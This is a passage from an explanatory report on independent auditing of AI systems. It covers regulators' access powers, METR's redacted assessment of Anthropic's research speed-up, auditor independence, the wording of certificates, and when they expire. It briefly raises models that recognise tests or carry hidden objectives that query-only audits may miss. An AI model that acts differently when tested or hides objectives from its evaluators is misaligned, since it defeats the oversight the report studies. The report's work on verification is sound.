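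| EU Code of Practice | The developer | "Appropriate" access, for at least 20 working days in most cases | The developer, which reports to the Commission's AI Office | The developer must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
| White House accord | The developer | No stated level | No stated rule | No legal penalty |
| US pre-release testing | The government | Up to 30 days before release, by agreement | The government | No formal penalty, but the government has used export controls against a model |
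| UK AI Security Institute | The institute does the testing | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute and the developer; the institute publishes some results | No legal penalty |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The maximum fine for refusing access would be €300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

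These powers belong to the Commission, so a hospital or bank that buys a chatbot can't use them. Some lawyers argue that the powers don't cover testing inside the developer's laboratory, because the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act provides for a separate conformity assessment, which the provider or a designated outside body carries out.

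The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The Code allows three standards of appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. For monitoring after release, the Code requires access to the chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. For evaluations before release, it also calls for training data and past test results where appropriate, though a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about when that is.

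In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, a signatory, describes the commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This wording lets the company choose its auditor and does not specify what the auditor may see or publish. Six companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Unless those standards also cover auditors' access, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it very little access.

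US government testing is separate from the accord. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models before release. Since 2025 its mandate has focused on national security, so it is unlikely to check whether a bank's chatbot misstates fees. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

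The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Customers therefore can't tell what the government tested or what a model had to do to pass.

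The UK's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on agreements with developers. But it tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and has obtained access that most assessors never get. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. AISI also publishes some of its findings, so customers can learn something from its tests. Voluntary access can be brief, however, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

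### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what a company may share voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort equaled about two and a half full-time employees, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They could not have learned most of this by querying Anthropic's models.

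METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

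Readers can judge these numbers for themselves, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

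METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a greater loss for readers, because other experts who might have interpreted the evidence differently can't see it.

Access to internal documents was most valuable for checking Anthropic's own report. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement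 matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, and an outsider with only the public version could not have known this.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

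METR had worked under tighter terms for a review that appeared two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under the arrangement announced in October. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information.

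In this case, the company invited the assessor, decided what it could see and had a say in what it could publish. METR still reached conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed, as it had in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size and how it framed its questions. These reviews are evidence of METR's independence, but they don't give the next assessor a right to the same access.

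### Paying and accrediting auditors

According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but its operational independence is harder to establish because it can't carry out this kind of assessment unless a company gives it access.

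The pool of expert evaluators is also small. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is partnering with AISI, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If METR's methods miss a problem, several companies and public bodies may miss it too.

Commercial auditors usually get their fees from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, lead auditors who own no shares in the company, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to keep consulting work strictly separate from auditing. That separation would matter for a consulting firm such as Accenture, which is also one of Anthropic's evaluators.

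In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for such a limit to work easily. A firm that audited all six companies in the December agreement for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

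They also propose an accreditation scheme for auditors and an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The existing AEF-1 standard for evaluations of frontier AI requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also calls for "sufficient technical access", but doesn't specify how much access each method needs.

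Many of the people recommending more audits would benefit from them. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has sensibly argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. On the other side, Google, a developer that would have to grant access, supported Hurel and colleagues' study of the risks of access. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but people with less at stake need to check their recommendations on how much auditing or security is necessary.

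Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for "auditing". Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgements. The redactions in METR's assessment are an example of this problem.

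Cotra's objection is strong for claims about loss of control but much weaker for narrower claims. Assessors already know how to test whether a chatbot misstates fees in more than 1% of answers, and how to prove that a small controller stays within its tilt limit. An accreditation scheme could begin with claims like these. An examiner can give an auditor a policy with a known failure rate or flaw and check the auditor's answer.

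## Writing the certificate and deciding when it expires

An assessor may write a long report on the antenna controller, but most people who rely on the report will read only a sentence or two. The certificate therefore has to state what the assessor checked and what could still go wrong. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

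### Two verdicts on one controller

Suppose the operator requires that no tilt change exceeds 1 degree and that coverage fails in fewer than 1% of hours. The table gives two invented verdicts on the same controller, one from an assessor who could only query it and one from an assessor who also had the weights. Each bound has 95% confidence.

| Part of the verdict | Queries only | With weights |
|---|---|---|
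| Tilt claim | Not proved; violations are rare at most | Proved for every load between 0 and 1 |
| Coverage claim | Supported | Supported |
| Version | Whatever answered at the vendor's interface from 2 to 6 November 2026 | The file with the printed hash |
| Access | Queries, the operator's simulator | Queries, the operator's simulator, readable weights |
| Refused by the vendor | Weights, training record | Training record |
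| How inputs were drawn | 3,000 random hours of last year's traffic; 3,000 random loads between 0 and 1 | The same hours; the proof needs no sample of loads |
| Failures | 12 hours; no loads | 12 hours |
| Upper bound | 0.65% of hours; 0.1% of loads | 0.65% of hours |
| Search effort | 20,000 further queries by an optimiser; largest change 0.3 degrees | Two unrelated verification tools, both set to a stricter limit of 0.99 degrees |
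| Could not detect | A large tilt in a narrow range of loads; coverage failures that appear only in service | Coverage failures that appear only in service |
| Lapses when | The service or the traffic changes, or on 1 June 2027 | The hash changes; for coverage, also when the traffic changes or on 1 June 2027 |

An assessor who can only query the controller can identify it on the certificate only by an address and some dates. If the vendor replaces the controller on 7 November, the operator may not notice. If the assessor had the controller's file, the operator could detect a change because the file would no longer match the hash printed on the certificate.

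The two verdicts differ most on tilt. The second rules out every oversized change, whereas the first can't rule out a violation rate of 0.1%, even after 20,000 extra queries, because an optimiser's failure to find a violation puts no bound on how often violations occur. At that rate, 1,000 antennas each making one decision a minute would make about 1,400 oversized changes a day.

The proof also holds if the toy controller recognises tests, because load is its only input and the proof covers every load, wherever it occurs. If the controller also received the date, the proof would have to cover every date on which the operator might use the controller.

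On coverage, the verdicts are identical because both assessors ran the same test, and having the weights didn't help.

The vendor refused to share the training record in both cases, but neither claim depended on it. The certificate should still list the refusal so readers can tell what the vendor withheld from what the assessor never requested.

### Wording that claims too much

When a company announces an audit, it can claim more than the audit showed. The table pairs some likely overstatements with wording that the evidence would support.

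| Overstatement | Corrected wording |
|---|---|
| "No failures found, so the controller is safe." | "No failures in 3,000 random loads. At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of such loads cause one." |
| "There is a 95% chance that the controller meets the limit." | "A controller that broke the limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time." |
| "All 10,000 attacks failed, so fewer than 0.03% would succeed." | "We tried 10,000 attacks by the listed methods and none worked. Other attacks may succeed." |
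| "The controller's tilting is proved safe." | "No single change exceeds 1 degree. We proved nothing about a series of changes." |
| "The chatbot has no hidden objective." | "We found none using queries, which have missed planted objectives in experiments." |
| "The bank's chatbot is certified." | "We tested this model, prompt and set of tools on these dates." |

A proof about one decision is especially easy to overstate, because "proved" sounds final. Such a proof doesn't cover the combined effect of many decisions. Even without its spike, the toy controller could move the antenna by 6 degrees in twenty small steps.

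GS and colleagues write that their procedure lets operators know the performance guarantee before deployment, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tried it in a real deployment. Until someone does, "guarantee in the simulator" would be more accurate.

### What aviation adds to test results

Tests can't demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires, so regulators also ask for evidence about how the developer worked. Under DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and show that their tests exercise the code. They need more evidence where a failure would be more dangerous.

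Neural networks don't fit this scheme well, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Test coverage is useful in ordinary software because an untested branch may hide an error. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing very little. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights either.

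The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *learning assurance*, set out in a March 2024 concept paper. Developers have to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, check the labels and document the training. They also have to keep the datasets and the software that processed them under version control. At a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) explained that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

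This evidence gives regulators reasons to expect fewer errors, but it doesn't give them a failure rate. A careful team can complete every step and still train a network with an error that nobody thought to look for.

Regulators have so far kept machine learning out of the functions where failure would be most dangerous. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only at level C or lower, and only if the developer trained it offline on labelled examples. An August 2025 draft of the industry's standard, from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), also goes no higher than level C and excludes models that keep learning in service.

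In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, details of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

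Europe's detailed specifications are still at the proposal stage. EASA published a first set in November 2025, but its concept paper at the time didn't fully address reinforcement learning, the method used to train the antenna controller. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

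### Certifying without the training record

EASA's concept paper covers the case where an aircraft manufacturer buys a trained model from a supplier that won't reveal how it trained the model. The manufacturer still has to define the operating domain, build its own test set, control versions, check that the model suits its purpose, and disable any functions it doesn't need.

The manufacturer may rely on the supplier's documents for several of the requirements about training. If these documents are inadequate, the manufacturer has to meet the requirements itself, which it probably couldn't do with only a query interface.

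Without the training record, an outside assessor of the antenna controller can still use much of this approach, including the defined operating domain, the independent test set, version control and monitoring in service. But the assessor can't cite how carefully the vendor trained the controller as grounds for claiming a lower failure rate than the tests can show. If the tests support a limit of 0.65%, the certificate should state that limit.

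*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) shows how to organise the available evidence into a structured argument that links it to safety claims, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. An assessor who laid out the antenna claims this way could mark every point where the argument needs evidence that the vendor withheld.

Other methods can fill only some of these gaps. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Proofs, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's design each meet some of the certification objectives. For example, the operator could put a shield between the policy and the antenna to reject any change above 1 degree or any position outside a safe range, and the assessor could certify those limits.

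### Agreeing changes in advance

Vendors often want to keep improving a policy after certification, but fully assessing every update would be slow. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices offer a partial solution. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell an AI-enabled device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

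In the three-part plan described by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer lists the modifications, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and together. The plan can cover automatic updates and changes for a single hospital or patient, but the device must keep its intended use. Changes outside the plan need a new application, as do most changes to the plan.

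The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised such plans under all three of its main review routes.

The antenna operator could write a similar plan into its contract. The vendor might be allowed to retrain the controller on newer traffic data, as long as the inputs and outputs stay the same. Each retrained version would have to pass a new tilt proof and a new random test of coverage. Any other change would require a full assessment.

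The plan also has to account for repeated attempts, for instance by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among ten planned updates. To show a failure rate below 1%, each version would then need 528 trials without a failure instead of 299.

An assessor who can only query the policy can't check whether the vendor kept to the plan. The vendor could add a new data source or change the training objective and still call the update routine retraining. The new tests would apply either way, but the assessor would have to trust the vendor's description of the change.

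### What ends a certificate

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A few weeks is a realistic lifetime for a certificate on a hosted chatbot whose developer changes it often, but a certificate for a frozen controller on the operator's own machine could stay valid much longer.

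The certificate expires when the policy's weights change, because the old tests were run on a different policy. If the network is small, the assessor may be able to rerun a proof in minutes. The statistical tests need fresh runs, although comparing the new version with the old one can sometimes replace them.

Suppose the assessor runs the old and new antenna controllers through the same 3,000 random hours, with the same simulated events, and the two controllers always take the same actions. At 95% confidence, they would behave differently in less than 0.1% of hours. Adding this 0.1% to the old controller's bound of 0.65% limits the new controller's failure rate to 0.75%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, since each bound could be wrong 5% of the time. This comparison is most useful when grading is slow, as with a medical model whose predictions take six months to check.

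A new prompt or tool can invalidate a certificate even if the weights stay the same. If a bank later lets its chatbot change customers' addresses, the chatbot can make errors that were impossible during the audit. But a proof that the bank's payment software rejects transfers above £500 still holds as long as nobody changes that software.

Changes in the operating domain can matter just as much. One of GS and colleagues' policies, which steers a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. It failed in 3.0% with 10% noise in the actuators, and in 68% with 10% noise in both the actuators and the sensors. The simulated car was also unreliable when its actions took effect late. Moving a controller from a local machine to a remote server may introduce such a delay.

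EASA's concept paper specifies which work a developer has to repeat after four kinds of change. The table simplifies its requirements.

| Change | New data | Training steps | Checks on the installed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same function at a new airport | Yes | Most | Most |
| A new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | All | All |
| Newer training software | No | All | All |
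| New hardware | No | None | All |

An airline's supplier that moves an unchanged model to new hardware can keep its evidence about data and training. An outside assessor without a training record lacks that evidence, so if the vendor changes the hardware behind a query interface, the assessor has to repeat the tests, or at least compare the service's answers before and after the change.

### Updating the bound after release

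Service records can strengthen a certificate or show that it was wrong. Suppose the operator picks 1,000 hours at random from the controller's first year, spread over many sites and days, and checks each for coverage failures. The Clopper-Pearson calculation used for the original tests also works for this sample. For example, if three of the hours contain failures, the upper limit on the hourly failure rate is 0.77% at 95% confidence.

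| Failures in 1,000 service hours | What follows for the claim of fewer than 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The data support it at 95% confidence |
| 5 to 15 | The data neither support nor refute it |
| 16 or more | The data refute it at 95% confidence |

In the middle range, the operator should check more hours. The certificate should specify in advance whether the controller stays in use during these checks, because the vendor and the operator will probably disagree about this once failures have occurred.

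If the operator checks every month, it has to divide the 5% among the planned checks or use a confidence sequence, as with any repeated test.

The operator should take the hours from complete logs, because customers report only some failures. It should also keep the service figures separate from the 3,000 simulated hours. Combining them would assume that the simulator matches the real network, and the service data can help test that assumption. If the controller failed in 0.4% of simulated hours but 2% of real ones, the assessor would need to correct the simulator before relying on it again.

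If the controller changes the tilt by more than 1 degree even once, at least one of the proof's assumptions was wrong. The operator may have installed a different file, the load may have gone outside the stated range, or the verification tool may have made an error. The operator should suspend the tilt certificate until someone finds the cause. The same incident would not contradict the queries-only verdict, which allows violations in up to 0.1% of loads.

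Investigators need enough information to reproduce the incident. EASA wants systems in service to record data for investigating accidents, monitoring performance and reassessing safety. For the antenna controller, the operator would have to store every input, the resulting action and the controller version that produced it.

If the vendor fixes the fault by retraining, the new controller starts with no service history. The vendor can't count the old controller's millions of trouble-free hours as evidence for the new one while dismissing the old one's failures as fixed. The assessor should replay the incident on the new version and repeat the random tests, since the retraining may have introduced new faults.
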